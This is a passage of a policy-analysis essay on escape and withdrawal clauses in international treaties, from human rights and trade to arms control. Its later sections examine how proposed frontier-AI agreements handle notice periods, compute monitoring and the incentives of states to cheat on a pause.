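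Statistical controls reduce these problems but do not remove them. The pandemic studies adjust for cases, deaths and the rule of law, but no dataset records a government's intentions, and *Pandemic Pass?* acknowledges that its results are not causal. Hafner-Burton and her colleagues ran an additional model because countries do not fall into emergencies at random, but it predicts which countries derogate, and their study does not measure what happened to people's rights afterwards. Neumayer's comparison over time has a related weakness, since a derogation and the crisis behind it usually begin together. To find the effect of a derogation notice, a researcher would need to compare similar governments in similar crises, where some governments derogated for reasons unrelated to how they meant to behave.

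Selection matters less when testing the claim that listing a right as non-derogable reliably protects it. Autocracies violated listed rights more during derogations, which shows that the list often failed, whatever led those governments to notify. The data can't show how many more people governments would have tortured without the list.

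## Do flexible clauses weaken agreements or make them possible?

A government that derogates from the ICCPR has to do little more than notify the United Nations. Under the original GATT rules, by contrast, a country that raised a tariff to rescue an industry had to compensate the exporters it hurt or accept their retaliation. Political scientists have used rules like this one to work out what a government should have to give up to suspend its treaty obligations temporarily. They argue that governments promise more when they know they can suspend an obligation if something unexpected goes wrong, but that if they give up nothing by doing so, they will do it so often that the promise loses its value.

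In this literature, an *escape clause* lets a state temporarily suspend some of its obligations without breaching or leaving the treaty. The term covers derogation clauses but not supreme-interests clauses, which let a state withdraw.

### Why an escape should have a price

*The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* (Rosendorff and Milner 2001) models two countries that trade repeatedly. Both do better when both keep tariffs low than when both raise them, but each does best when only it raises them. The usual solution is for each country to threaten permanent retaliation if the other cheats, which works as long as the gain from cheating is smaller than the value of future cooperation.

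In the model, the temptation depends on politics at home, which no government can fully predict. For example, a flood of cheap imports might close steel mills just before an election. If such shocks can be large enough, the threat will eventually fail to deter a government. That government raises its tariffs and the agreement collapses for good, although both countries would have gained from resuming it a year later.

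Rosendorff and Milner then let a government raise its tariffs for one period if it openly pays a penalty. The other country does not retaliate, because it may want the same tolerance later. The government raises its tariffs only when the temptation to do so exceeds the penalty, and it abandons the agreement only if the penalty is greater than the value of staying in. No court has to collect the penalty, since a country that raises tariffs without paying is treated as a cheat and faces permanent retaliation. The trade organisation only has to tell its members whether the country has paid.

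Such a clause may also make the agreement easier to conclude. James Fearon argued in 1998 that states bargain harder over a deal they expect to last, because they will have to live with the terms. If each side can occasionally escape its obligations, less depends on the initial terms.

The GATT's history fits the claim that governments prefer easy escapes. Its official escape clause, Article XIX, required strong proof that imports had seriously injured an industry, as well as compensation for exporters. Countries invoked it only 150 times between 1950 and 1994. From 1970 on, they imposed antidumping duties more than 2,000 times. These are extra tariffs on goods that foreigners sell at less than fair value, and they required no compensation. Some countries also avoided the official procedure by pressing exporters into "voluntary" limits on their sales. When governments rewrote the rules in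 the 1990s, they banned these limits and made Article XIX easier to use by removing exporters' right to retaliate for the first three years. They had concluded that if a clause was too hard to use, governments would find worse ways around it.

*Exiting Treaties* (2005), by the law professor Laurence Helfer, examined permanent exits, which scholars had largely ignored. A withdrawal clause insures a state against a treaty that turns out badly. But drafters also have to discourage states from leaving whenever it suits them, usually by attaching conditions. Having to wait out a notice period can deter a state from leaving, just as a penalty can. According to *Exit Clauses* (Huysmans and Crombez, 2016), more than half of the treaties in one large sample depart from the Vienna Convention's default of twelve months' notice.

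The Paris Agreement on climate change shows how much a waiting period can delay a withdrawal. A country cannot give notice of withdrawal during its first three years in the agreement, and it must wait another twelve months after giving notice. President Trump announced in June 2017 that the United States would leave, but it could not do so until 4 November 2020, the day after the election he lost. His successor brought the country back in after it had been out for only 107 days. When Trump withdrew again, the three-year bar had expired, so the exit took only a year.

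### An illustration with invented numbers

Suppose Tavia loses 2 by keeping to the inland-sea treaty's limit on warships in an ordinary year, and 14 in a rare bad year, such as the year an armed group seized its oil terminal. If Tavia quit the treaty, it would lose future cooperation worth 12.

If the treaty has no escape clause, Tavia complies in an ordinary year, because giving up 2 is better than losing 12. In a bad year, Tavia would lose more by complying than the treaty is worth, so it quits, even though it would gladly have gone back to the limit a year later.

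Now suppose any member can exceed the limit for one year by paying a fee.

| Fee | What Tavia does in an ordinary year | What Tavia does in a bad year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pays 1 to avoid a cost of 2 | Pays 1 to avoid a cost of 14 |
| 7 | Complies, at a cost of 2 | Pays 7 and stays in the treaty |
| 13 | Complies, at a cost of 2 | Quits, because losing 12 is cheaper than paying 13 |

Any fee between 2 and 12 works as well as 7. Below 2, Tavia pays every year, so the limit has no effect. Above 12, Tavia behaves as if there were no escape clause.

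The choice of fee within that range matters more if circumstances vary. A fee of 3 would let Tavia exceed the limit in a merely awkward year, when complying cost 5. A fee of 11 would prevent this, but it would also make a neighbour leave the treaty if that neighbour had a bad year and valued the treaty at only 10.

The example leaves out three things that matter a great deal in security.

**Hidden information.** Tavia's neighbours cannot see what compliance costs it. A fee is partly meant to solve this, because a government that pays 7 shows that its year really is bad, and nobody has to rule on whether there is an emergency. But the drafters need rough estimates of the three numbers to set the fee, and each government has reason to misstate its own. *Enforcement, Private Political Pressure and the GATT/WTO Escape Clause* (Bagwell and Staiger, 2004) studies agreements in which each government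 privately knows how much political pressure it is under. A single fee also treats members unequally, because a rich government may find 7 trivial even in a good year, while a poor one may be unable to pay it in a crisis.

**Irreversible gains.** A tariff stops protecting an industry when the government removes it, but a warship built during a year of escape can last for decades. Suppose the ships Tavia builds in one year give it a lasting advantage worth 8. Escaping in an ordinary year then saves it 2 and adds this 8, so it will pay any fee below 10. Only fees between 10 and 12 now work, where before any fee between 2 and 12 did. If the lasting advantage is worth more than 10, no fee works, and Tavia would do better to quit in an ordinary year. Drafters could restore the wider range by requiring Tavia to scrap the extra ships afterwards, if inspectors could confirm that it had.

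**The other side's reaction.** The example assumes that Kellan waits while Tavia builds. If Kellan starts building too, the treaty becomes less valuable to everyone. If its value to Tavia fell from 12 to 6, Tavia would leave rather than pay a fee of 7, and Tavia's use of the escape clause would have led to the collapse that the clause was meant to prevent.

### Deep promises and easy exits

Johns (2014), in *Depth versus rigidity in the design of international trade agreements*, distinguishes how much an agreement demands (its depth) from how hard it is to escape (its rigidity). In her model, greater depth makes full compliance less likely and the agreement less stable. Greater rigidity makes compliance more likely, but it also reduces stability because a government under heavy pressure leaves the agreement instead of temporarily escaping its obligations. Drafters who want a demanding agreement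 to last therefore have a reason to make it flexible, and Johns expects the deeper treaties that states sign to be less rigid.

Preferential trade agreements, in which a few countries give one another better terms than they give outsiders, follow this pattern. Baccini, Dür and Elsig found in *The Politics of Trade Agreement Design* that deeper agreements are also more flexible, though the link is weaker for democracies. Their finding describes what governments write into agreements, so it cannot show that governments would have refused the deeper commitments without the flexible clauses.

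Kucik and Reinhardt (2008), in *Does Flexibility Promote Cooperation?*, came closer to testing that claim, for which they noted researchers had produced little evidence. They studied antidumping duties, which a country can use only if it has its own law and officials to impose them. Some governments could therefore escape their commitments more easily than others under the same treaty. Governments with this ability were more likely to join the WTO, accepted tighter ceilings on their tariffs and charged lower tariffs in practice. Kucik and Reinhardt adjusted their estimates for the possibility that governments may pass an antidumping law because they plan to join.

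Their result is good evidence that flexibility can increase commitment, at least in trade, and it suggests that the theoretical case against easy escapes needs qualifying. Governments used antidumping duties thousands of times, yet world trade rules survived and tariffs stayed low for most goods. One reason may be that each duty affects a particular product, so a government can protect its steel pipe industry and keep its promises on everything else. Limits on weapons are harder to divide this way, because a state that exceeds its limit on one type of missile may upset the overall military balance.

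### Do states avoid treaties that are hard to leave?

Withdrawal clauses are much more common than escape clauses. Koremenos (2016), in *Escape clauses and withdrawal clauses*, examined a random sample of 234 agreements on economics, the environment, human rights and security, all registered with the United Nations. She found withdrawal clauses in 70% of them and escape clauses in 19%. Only 13 agreements had no withdrawal clause, escape clause or time limit. She argues that the details, such as whether a state needs approval to use an escape clause and how long it must wait to withdraw, stop governments from using these clauses opportunistically.

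An earlier study, *Exit, No Exit* (Koremenos and Nau, 2010), looked at notice periods in 86 agreements, 24 of them environmental. Notice periods tended to be longer when members had a strong incentive to cheat. This makes sense if the main danger is a sudden exit that lets a state exploit the others.

Arms control does not fit this pattern well. The parties have strong reasons to cheat, yet notice periods are usually six months or less. Drafters also have to consider that a long notice period binds a state that wants to leave because another has cheated. In 1963 the CIA's director preferred a short period for roughly this reason. *Power, Exit Costs, and Renegotiation in International Law* argues that multilateral agreements are more likely than bilateral ones to be easy to leave. Arms control treaties fit that claim only loosely, since the bilateral New START required no more notice than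 the multilateral NPT.

Long notice periods for withdrawal do not seem to deter governments from signing treaties. *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement signature preferences* (Peacock, Morin and Tremblay-Auger, 2020) examines 619 environmental treaties, mainly over the years 2004 to 2014. States were more likely to sign treaties with relatively long notice periods, though few treaties had them. A state was also more likely to sign a treaty if it had already signed many with the same type of exit clause.

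Peacock and colleagues suggest that legal advisers like familiar wording, partly because approving it again confirms their earlier advice. This may help explain why arms control drafters have reused the same sentence since 1963. But the finding on notice periods may not apply to weapons. An extra year in an environmental treaty does a government little harm, as Peacock and colleagues point out, but an extra year under an arms limit during a crisis could make it lose a war. They also mainly measure whether governments sign a treaty, which comes before the harder decision to ratify it.

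### What leaving costs a state

Withdrawal clauses rarely set a penalty for leaving, but the other members may impose one informally. *Damaged Relations* (Schmidt 2023) measures this informal penalty by counting how often other governments join treaties to which the departing state already belongs.

Schmidt assembled 2,579 multilateral treaties from the United Nations' registry for the years 1945 to 2010. States had ratified them 74,255 times and withdrawn 1,430 times, or about once for every 52 ratifications. He focused on 222 cases in which a state was the first to leave a treaty that remained in force for the others. He then compared the remaining members with states outside the treaty, before and after the exit. The two groups were similar in their trade and past cooperation with the departing state, and in features such as their power and level of democracy.

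In the seven years after an exit, the remaining members joined 7.9% fewer treaties with the departing state than states outside the treaty did. For a typical treaty with 25 members, this means 29 fewer ratifications than the expected 368. The decline began only after the state had announced its exit, which makes it less likely that relations had already worsened for other reasons. States outside the treaty did not change their behaviour. Schmidt concludes that governments react mainly to broken commitments they have experienced themselves, and less to a general reputation for unreliability.

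A state that left a treaty suffered more damage if it was a major power, or if the treaty was large or was the founding charter of an international organisation. After exits from economic and security treaties, the damage also spread to other policy areas. It spread much less after exits from human rights and environmental treaties, whose members suffer less directly when one of them leaves.

Of the 222 exits, however, only nine were from security treaties. Schmidt analysed them together with the far more numerous economic ones, so the result is weak evidence about arms control in particular. The data also stop in 2010 and exclude bilateral treaties, so they miss the American and Russian exits from the INF, Open Skies and CFE treaties. Counting ratifications gives a minor technical agreement the same weight as a nuclear one.

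Because he had so few security cases, Schmidt also studied France's departure in 1966 from an agreement on the status of NATO forces. President de Gaulle also demanded that American troops leave France. President Johnson ordered his officials not to retaliate, but senior American and West German officials still pressed France for larger concessions in the talks that followed. NATO members joined fewer treaties with France from 1966, but by 1972 the rate had returned to its earlier level. Governments outside the alliance hardly reacted, except for the Soviet Union, whose ambassador said it would be happy to sign a treaty with France.

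This informal penalty helps an escape clause to work. Part of the 12 that Tavia would lose by quitting is its neighbours' goodwill, and the more goodwill it stands to lose, the higher the fee the drafters can set without making it quit. But the penalty Schmidt measured is modest and would hardly restrain a government that feared for its survival.

### Threats to leave, and the American exits of 2026

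Governments may want an exit clause because it lets them threaten to leave. In *Exit from International Organizations*, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2025) studied withdrawals and forced suspensions across 198 states and 534 organisations over more than a century. They argue that states leave because their preferences have diverged from other members', and that leaving is often a way to negotiate for change. They also find that leaving damages a state's reputation and its cooperation in other areas.

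According to a United Nations University policy brief (2026), withdrawal is often a last resort for states that have failed to change an organisation from within. States that leave have often been losing power relative to others. Most threats to leave are not carried out, and Iran's have not been so far. But constant threats to leave give other members less reason to rely on a treaty.

In January 2026 the Trump administration announced that the United States would withdraw from 66 international organisations, including 31 UN bodies. Secretary of State Rubio called them redundant, mismanaged, ineffective or contrary to American interests, according to the American Society of International Law. They had received less than 3% of US payments to international organisations in 2023, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s Selective Exit From Global Groups Is Tamer Than Feared* (2026). But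 the list also included the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, which is very important despite its low cost.

A government that calls an organisation redundant is probably not trying to reform it, so the bargaining account explains these exits less well than it explains most threats. Schmidt's results suggest that the United States will lose more than a small state would, because it is a major power and is leaving well-known bodies as well as obscure ones. The Loop's *US withdrawal from major environmental international organisations weakens its credibility* predicts losses for diplomacy as well as research. It is too early to measure them, since the effect Schmidt found built up over several years and was largest in the fourth.

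Researchers also disagree about whether one state's withdrawal leads others to withdraw. Earlier work by von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, cited by Schmidt, found that one state's exit makes further exits from the same body more likely. Arias, in *When Trump withdraws from global agreements, will the public follow?*, thinks such cascades are unlikely because public support abroad mostly holds up after an American withdrawal. Both findings could be right if governments sometimes leave agreements that their voters still support. When a rival leaves a treaty that limits weapons, governments have another reason to follow, because the rival can threaten them.

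### From tariffs to weapons

Rosendorff and Milner noted that the ABM Treaty, the INF Treaty and most of the SALT agreements on nuclear missiles had no provision for temporary escape. They suggested that this was because political leaders face fewer unpleasant surprises at home over arms control than over trade. The public and interest groups are less involved, and the armed forces often take part in the negotiations, so they are less likely to oppose the result.

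That may be true, but the surprises that worry arms control negotiators mostly come from abroad, like the Chinese test that the Americans feared in 1963. A more likely reason for leaving out temporary escapes is that a rival cannot safely tolerate them. An exporter that loses a year's sales can usually recover, but a country that falls behind in a new weapon may be in danger within the year. The trade model depends on the other side accepting an escape now in return for being allowed its own later.

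According to Rosendorff and Milner, James Morrow argued that agreements on prisoners of war are often robust even though soldiers regularly break them. Governments must police their own soldiers and publicly punish gross violations, which lets other states see that an army's misconduct is not its government's policy, much as they can see a country pay for a tariff. Unlike a limit on missiles, though, these agreements legally bind each side even if the other violates them, and mistreating prisoners gives an army little lasting military advantage.

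States have suspended treaties that had no clause allowing suspension, as Russia did with the CFE and New START treaties. Russia improvised those suspensions, so there was no agreement on what it owed the other parties or when the suspensions would end. GATT officials had faced a similar problem when states used "voluntary" export limits instead of the official escape clause, and they responded by making the clause more attractive to use.

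Arms control drafters who wanted to copy this approach would have to require something different from a country that used the escape clause. In trade, a country that raises one tariff can lower another, which partly makes up for the harm. Money would not protect Kellan from Tavia's new frigate. Tavia might instead have to admit more inspectors while the ship was in service, let its neighbours add ships of the same size, and scrap its own when the year ended. These conditions would make the escape burdensome for Tavia and reduce the danger to Kellan.

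## What do draft AI agreements say about leaving, and how much notice would be enough?

No treaty limits frontier AI, meaning the most capable AI systems of the day, and the meeting of the American, Russian and Chinese presidents in Shenzhen in November 2026 did not produce one. But researchers have drafted such agreements, and have had to decide how a state could leave. The exit terms matter because a country could leave for six months, train an AI system, and still have that system if it rejoined.

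Three designs from 2025 and 2026 differ widely on withdrawal. The first lets a state leave after a year if it gives up its AI chips. The second lets a state leave after four months and keep everything it has. Under the third, rivals can destroy each other's data centres if the deal fails.

### A right to leave, but without the chips

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) wrote a full treaty text for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They want no one to build *superintelligence*, AI substantially smarter than humans at every mental task, until someone knows how to do so safely, because they fear it would otherwise lead to human extinction. The United States and China would lead the coalition and be the first members of its Executive Council. The treaty would ban the largest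 training runs and require owners to keep any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s (worth about $500,000 in total in 2025) in monitored facilities.

Article XV of the draft copies the supreme-interests clause almost word for word. A state that decides to leave must give 12 months' notice to the treaty's technical body. Unlike the NPT, the draft does not require the state to explain which extraordinary events led to its decision, so the other members would have no specific claim to check.

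During the 12 months, the departing state must help the others confirm that it won't be able to develop or run dangerous AI after it leaves. It must move its large chip clusters and advanced chip-making equipment to a place outside the country that the Council approves, or permanently disable them. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that this goes beyond anything they readily found in older withdrawal clauses. The draft also goes further than the 2008 American and South Korean proposal for states leaving the NPT, because it would cover even chips that a country had designed and made itself.

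A state that left would also remain open to attack. Article XII allows "protective actions" against any country, member or not, if there is credible evidence that it is working towards superintelligence. These include cyber sabotage, seizing chips and military strikes on AI hardware. They must be necessary and proportionate, and a government must first try other means, such as sanctions, except in an emergency. The attacker must publish its targets and the conditions under which it will stop, and the Council reviews the action. Members promise not to treat such an attack as aggression.

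That promise would not bind a state that had left. The UN Charter, which prevails over other treaties, recognises a right of self-defence against an armed attack. Some governments extend this right to an imminent attack, but training an AI system is not an armed attack in any ordinary sense. A former member whose data centres were bombed would have a good case that the attack was illegal, and could cite the Security Council's condemnation of Israel's 1981 strike on Iraq.

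A state that left on these terms would gain little. Suppose Tavia withdraws and does everything Article XV requires. It escapes the inspectors and the limits on research, but it has no large computers left, and its neighbours may still attack it if it builds new ones. A government that wanted superintelligence would therefore refuse to hand over its chips.

The clause may be most useful for exposing that refusal. Under the NPT, a government can comply until the last day of its notice period and reveal nothing about its plans. Under the MIRI draft, Tavia would have to dismantle data centres while it was still bound, and if it stalled, the others could learn its intentions months before its obligations ended. The draft has no timetable for the removal, but one would be easy to add, such as a quarter of the chips every three months.

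The clause is weakest against the United States and China, the two most important members. The Council must agree by consensus before inspectors can visit a suspected site, so either country could block an inspection on its own territory. Both also have nuclear weapons, which would make an attack on their data centres extremely dangerous. Scher and colleagues admit that penalties did not stop North Korea, and suggest stronger measures that negotiators could add. The United States and China could install switches that let each permanently shut down the other's chip clusters. Chips could need regular approval from several countries to keep working. Or states could put important data centres in third countries, which could confiscate them if the owner left the agreement.

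### Four months' notice, or no exit clause at all

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, imagines a treaty between China and the NATO countries that caps the computing power anyone may use to train an AI system. Finke assumes that members cannot switch off each other's chips, so a powerful state would stay in the treaty mainly to protect its reputation. If it had no lawful way to leave, it might break the rules instead.

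The treaty would run for five years. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for safely raising the cap, such as progress in controlling AI systems and preventing their misuse. If the members could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the treaty for two years or let it end. Finke recognises that any fixed term has a drawback, because companies expecting no renewal could spend the last months preparing to race. During the term, a member could withdraw over extraordinary events with four months' notice.

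Finke bases the four-month notice period on a scenario in which an outside state that is far behind in AI acquires enough chips for a training run at the treaty's limit and starts building a data centre for them. Members need to be free of the treaty in time to stay ahead. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, and the fastest planned for a gigawatt-scale one is 12 months. Finke uses the shorter time, so a member that gave notice on the day construction began would be free at about the time the outside state could switch on its chips.

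That leaves no time to discover the building site or decide what to do about it. If Tavia found the site by satellite after six weeks and its government debated for another two weeks, Tavia would still be bound for two months after the data centre opened. Tavia would have some slack, because the outsider would still need time to train its system once the centre opened. Finke also warns that construction may get faster, in which case four months would be too long.

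Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if no outside state had a realistic chance of building frontier AI, citing the relative success of the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 and the disputes over exits from the ABM Treaty and the NPT. But any member of the naval treaty could end it for everyone by giving two years' notice, as Japan did, though not before it had run for about 14 years. The naval treaty is therefore a precedent for a fixed term without early withdrawal, not for an agreement that states can never leave.

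Without an exit clause, a member threatened by a new outside rival would have to plead changed circumstances under the Vienna Convention. Finke thinks the rise of such a rival is a likely case for this plea. But negotiators who left out the clause because they saw no outside competitors would have discussed whether any might emerge. Their discussion would help prove that the absence of rivals was an essential basis of the treaty, but it would also suggest that they had foreseen the danger, and that foresight would defeat the plea.

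### Plan A and the destruction of computers

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, published its scenario *AI 2040* in July 2026. Its recommended course, Plan A, would spread the development of superintelligence over "maybe a decade or so", a co-author told Axios (*First look*, 2026). In the scenario, the United States and China reach a deal in 2029. They pause development in 2035, when AI matches top human experts, and resume it in 2040, according to the summary in Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026).

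Both countries keep building data centres under the deal, which makes its collapse more dangerous. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* compares the accumulated chips to fuel that a spark could ignite. If computing power doubled every six months, as Gan assumes, it would grow about a thousandfold during a five-year pause. A government that abandoned the deal could then use all of its computing power for AI research.

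Forethought argues that how much this matters depends on what would happen without a deal. If AI were almost certain to cause human extinction anyway, a faster race could hardly make things worse. But if the risk were only 10%, because a chip shortage would have kept progress slow, a failed deal could cause the sudden acceleration that the shortage would have prevented.

Plan A's remedy is *mutually assured compute destruction*. The United States would put almost all its data centres in Mongolia, and its chips would need encrypted messages from China to keep running. China would put data centres in Canada, according to Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*. Each country could destroy the other's computing power but would have to expect to lose its own in return. These measures resemble MIRI's optional extras, but Plan A depends on them. They make a notice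 period less important because the other side could respond almost immediately.

Friedman reports that the analysis behind Plan A gives the agreement roughly a 48% chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years. Planning for what happens after a collapse therefore matters about as much as planning for the years when the deal holds. Friedman also says individual authors put the chance that governments will try the plan at 3 to 15%, while *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of an interview with Kokotajlo, gives 5 to 20% for Plan A or something like it.

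### Why would a great power agree?

Friedman thinks no version of Plan A would be acceptable to both the United States and China. The plan would give China access to American algorithms and time to catch up, which Washington would probably refuse. If the deal instead preserved a decisive American lead, Beijing would see it as a way to hold China back. Inspections could show whether each side was keeping its promises, but they would not give either side a reason to keep accepting the deal as the balance of power changed.

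The blog post *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* doubts that China would feel it needs such an agreement. It puts the American lead in AI at perhaps eight months and notes that China leads in batteries, industrial robots, electricity production and much else. Kokotajlo replied that the case for China signing would be much weaker if it caught up, or did not realise that a gap of a few months could be fatal. He added that the United States would then have more reason to want a deal, since the country that is falling behind usually does. On this reasoning, one of the two countries would always be interested, but an agreement needs both at the same time.

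Scher and colleagues make a different argument. They think a race to superintelligence would leave everyone worse off, including the winner, so a government that understood this would gain from making withdrawal hard. They concede that the political will does not exist yet. A government that shared their view would also have little wish to leave, so strict terms would matter mainly if a later government disagreed. That is a sensible reason to want them, but today's leaders would have to let a rival constrain their successors.

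### Pulling the trigger for other reasons

A government might use Plan A's means of destruction for reasons unrelated to AI safety. In the blog post's example, the Chinese economy depends less on AI chips than the American one, so China could gain an advantage by provoking the destruction of everyone's chips. An unstable leader might do the same in an unrelated crisis. The losses would be enormous, since American output in the scenario grows by more than 80% a year from 2033, according to the review *Plan A by AI 2040*. The reviewer thinks growth of 30 to 60% a year is more likely, but even that would make the data centres vital to the economy.

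A government that deprives its rival of computers must expect to lose its own too. This deters it only if both countries would suffer about equally. Negotiators could require each country to place the same number of chips within the other's reach, but they could not make the two economies equally dependent on those chips.

The signal for using these weapons would also be much less clear than in nuclear deterrence. Radar can detect a missile launch, and each side knows that the other can see it. Governments deciding whether an AI project had become dangerous would have to rely on experts who often disagree. Friedman adds that nuclear forces can be built to survive a first strike, whereas these data centres would be exposed. In a false alarm, a government might attack or seize its rival's computers before losing its own. Canada and Mongolia would also have their own interests and might not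 want to host such targets.

### What happens before destruction?

The blog post's main objection is that Plan A has no procedure for settling disputes without destroying anything. In the scenario, a Chinese company finds in 2031 that it may be able to build AI that goes on learning while it works. Chinese regulators think this is fine, but the Americans want to ban it because they assess each system's safety before its release. The American president calls Xi Jinping, and they bargain, threaten and yell until Xi agrees to a mutual ban. The blog post argues that states sign agreements to avoid settling every dispute this way, and would hesitate to sign one that lacked a procedure for disputes.

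Kokotajlo replied that the authors had debated how much structure to propose and thought they had chosen well. He argued that open research and mutual vulnerability would improve on the current situation even if governments had to "muddle through" each dispute, and he invited critics to suggest a better system.

The reply is fair as a comparison with having no deal, but getting governments to sign would still be difficult. A president asked to put the country's economy within a rival's reach will want to know what steps come before the use of force. The MIRI draft shows that such steps are easy enough to write down. A state accused of a violation must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If the Council orders an inspection, the state has 24 hours to admit the inspectors. If the Council finds a violation, it can require more monitoring, take away chips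 or call for sanctions.

These steps would work well against a small member. But in a serious dispute between the United States and China, either country could refuse to consent to an inspection. The two leaders would then have to talk by telephone, as in Plan A, though they would at least have exchanged explanations first.

### How a pause reduces the time to respond

To set a notice period, drafters need to know how quickly a state could get ahead after breaking or leaving the agreement. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, has modelled this for secret violations. In the model, a leader and a follower six months behind agree to stop improving their AI. Before the pause, the follower advances through its own research and by picking up the leader's ideas, which closes about a tenth of the gap each month. At first, the borrowed ideas account for 81% of the follower's progress.

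If only the leader stops, the follower has less to borrow as it gets closer, so it needs 12 months to catch up, twice its original lag. In the simplest version of the model, the catch-up time is ln(1 + *dG*/*a*) ÷ *d*, where *G* is the gap, *d* is the share of the gap that borrowing closes each month, and *a* is the speed of the follower's own research. Scher and colleagues expect a Chinese company to catch up with a paused United States in about six months. Gan's model would give the same figure if all the follower's progress came from its own research.

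While both countries pause, the gap between them stays the same, but they keep installing chips. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months. Research speed doubles only every 12 months, because extra chips bring diminishing returns. A follower that breaks the pause in its second year therefore has the same gap to close but does research faster. The time it needs to catch up falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 8.61 months after one year and 5.74 months after two.

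Inspectors therefore have less time to discover a violation. In Gan's example, each government gets a payoff of 2.5 if both keep the agreement and 1.0 if both race. A government gets 3.2 if it advances secretly and its rival doesn't respond, and 0.6 if it waits while its rival advances. A government caught in time gets only 1.0, because its rival restarts and both race.

Suppose inspectors find evidence of a continuing violation at an average rate of *m* times a month. The chance that they find it within *w* months is then 1 − e^(−*mw*). Cheating stops being worthwhile when *m* is at least:

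*m* = ln[(3.2 − 1.0) ÷ (2.5 − 1.0)] ÷ *w* = 0.383 ÷ *w*

The numerator of the fraction in brackets is how much more a side gains by cheating successfully than by racing, and the denominator is what both sides gain from cooperating. The agreement needs more monitoring when a violation is more tempting or when there is less time to catch it.

In the example, monitoring also reduces each government's payoff by 27 times the monitoring rate, *m*. Cooperation is worth only 1.5 more than a race, so neither government will accept a rate above 1.5 ÷ 27, or about 0.056 findings a month. At that rate, inspectors need at least 6.89 months to make cheating unattractive. After 18.9 months, the follower can catch up in less time than that, so the agreement can no longer hold.

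| Months into the pause | Catch-up time (months) | Findings per month needed | Payoff from cooperating, after monitoring costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

By month 24, a race would be worth 1.0 and cooperation only 0.70, so neither government would want to pay for inspectors, even though they could still deter cheating.

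Deterrence here means only that a government does not expect to gain by cheating. At the start of the pause, the required monitoring would have only a 32% chance of catching a violation in time, so a government that cheated anyway would succeed about two times in three. To reduce that to one in ten, inspectors would need a rate of 0.19, more than three times the rate the governments in the example would fund. A country that thought losing the race meant losing its independence would probably want the higher rate.

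### How much depends on the chosen numbers

Gan presents the inputs as illustrative and says there is no evidence to guide the values the example assigns to survival and strategic control. The date of 18.9 months is therefore not a forecast for a real treaty, and it changes a lot when the inputs are varied one at a time.

| Change to the example | When cooperation can hold |
|---|---|
| None | Through month 18.9 |
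| Monitoring costs half as much | Through month 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| Computing power doubles every three months | Through month 10.9 |
| Restarting after a discovery takes two months | Through month 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research, and inspectors verify it | Through month 25.5 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | Never |

The last row may matter most for the United States and China. A follower that is six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader catches up in 4.4 months at the start of the pause, and in 2.37 months after a year. But if monitoring cost half as much, even these two countries could begin an agreement.

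Gan also points out that, in the model, the leader loses if a follower overtakes it during the pause. In the basic case, a follower that starts cheating on the first day does overtake the paused leader, but the leader restarts on schedule and still reaches the final level of AI first. If only the final winner matters, the cheating fails. The model's date is therefore relevant if a temporary lead is itself dangerous, for instance because a country could use it for a cyberattack.

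The scenario's estimate of the risk of catastrophe is much higher than that of the governments in Gan's example. At that level of risk, a race would be so dangerous that the leader would at first prefer to keep waiting even after discovering a violation, so the follower would have no reason to fear a response. Safety research during the pause makes racing less dangerous and the threat to restart more believable, so cooperation becomes possible at month 6.1, but it can hold only until month 10.4.

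These results are a warning for Plan A, whose pause would last five years. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* says a secret Chinese project would be overwhelmingly likely to fail if the inspections work as planned. The interview summary's reason is that a project using smuggled chips could not keep up with the open ones. That argument is good while the open projects are still advancing, but once they have paused, even a slower secret project could overtake them.

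### From secret cheating to open withdrawal

Gan does not model a state that announces its departure and waits, so applying the results to notice periods is an inference. If a state gives honest notice, the other members do not have to detect its plan to leave, and inspectors can check that it keeps the pause until its exit date.

Suppose the follower gives notice 12 months into a pause and complies until its withdrawal takes effect, while the leader stays paused throughout. We can estimate when the follower would overtake the leader by interpolating Gan's figures.

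| Notice period | Catch-up time after the exit | Time from notice to overtaking |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | About 7.6 months | About 11.6 months |
| 12 months | 5.7 months | 17.7 months |

The longer period gives the leader about six more months of warning rather than eight, because the follower keeps installing chips during its notice period and can work faster when it ends. The MIRI draft prevents this by taking the chips away before a state leaves, while Finke's draft would let the state keep them.

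If the follower starts cheating on the day it gives notice, it catches up after 8.61 months, more than three months before a one-year notice period ends. A long notice period therefore protects the other members only if inspectors can keep working until it ends. The INF Treaty is a discouraging precedent, because both sides suspended their obligations on the first day of the notice period.

The other members also need time to restart their own programmes. Gan tries delays of one and two months, which would fit within even Finke's short notice period. But the other members would remain legally bound after the first state left. If Kellan spent three months trying to persuade Tavia to stay and only then gave its own notice, it would be free three months after Tavia. Drafters could avoid this by letting any member leave on the same day as the first. New START and the Washington Naval Treaty went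 further and ended the limits for everyone. Such a rule risks letting one government's notice end the whole agreement, but a limit on AI would probably not survive the departure of a leading country anyway.

Notice matters more to a follower when the leader leaves, because the leader is already ahead when it restarts and the follower may never catch up. A year's notice would give the follower more time to bargain and prepare its own restart than four months would.

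How much notice is enough thus depends on what the members have to do during that time. A few months may be enough if they only need to restart their research. Removing every large chip cluster and chip factory from a country would take much longer, which is why the MIRI draft proposes 12 months.

### The rival outside the treaty

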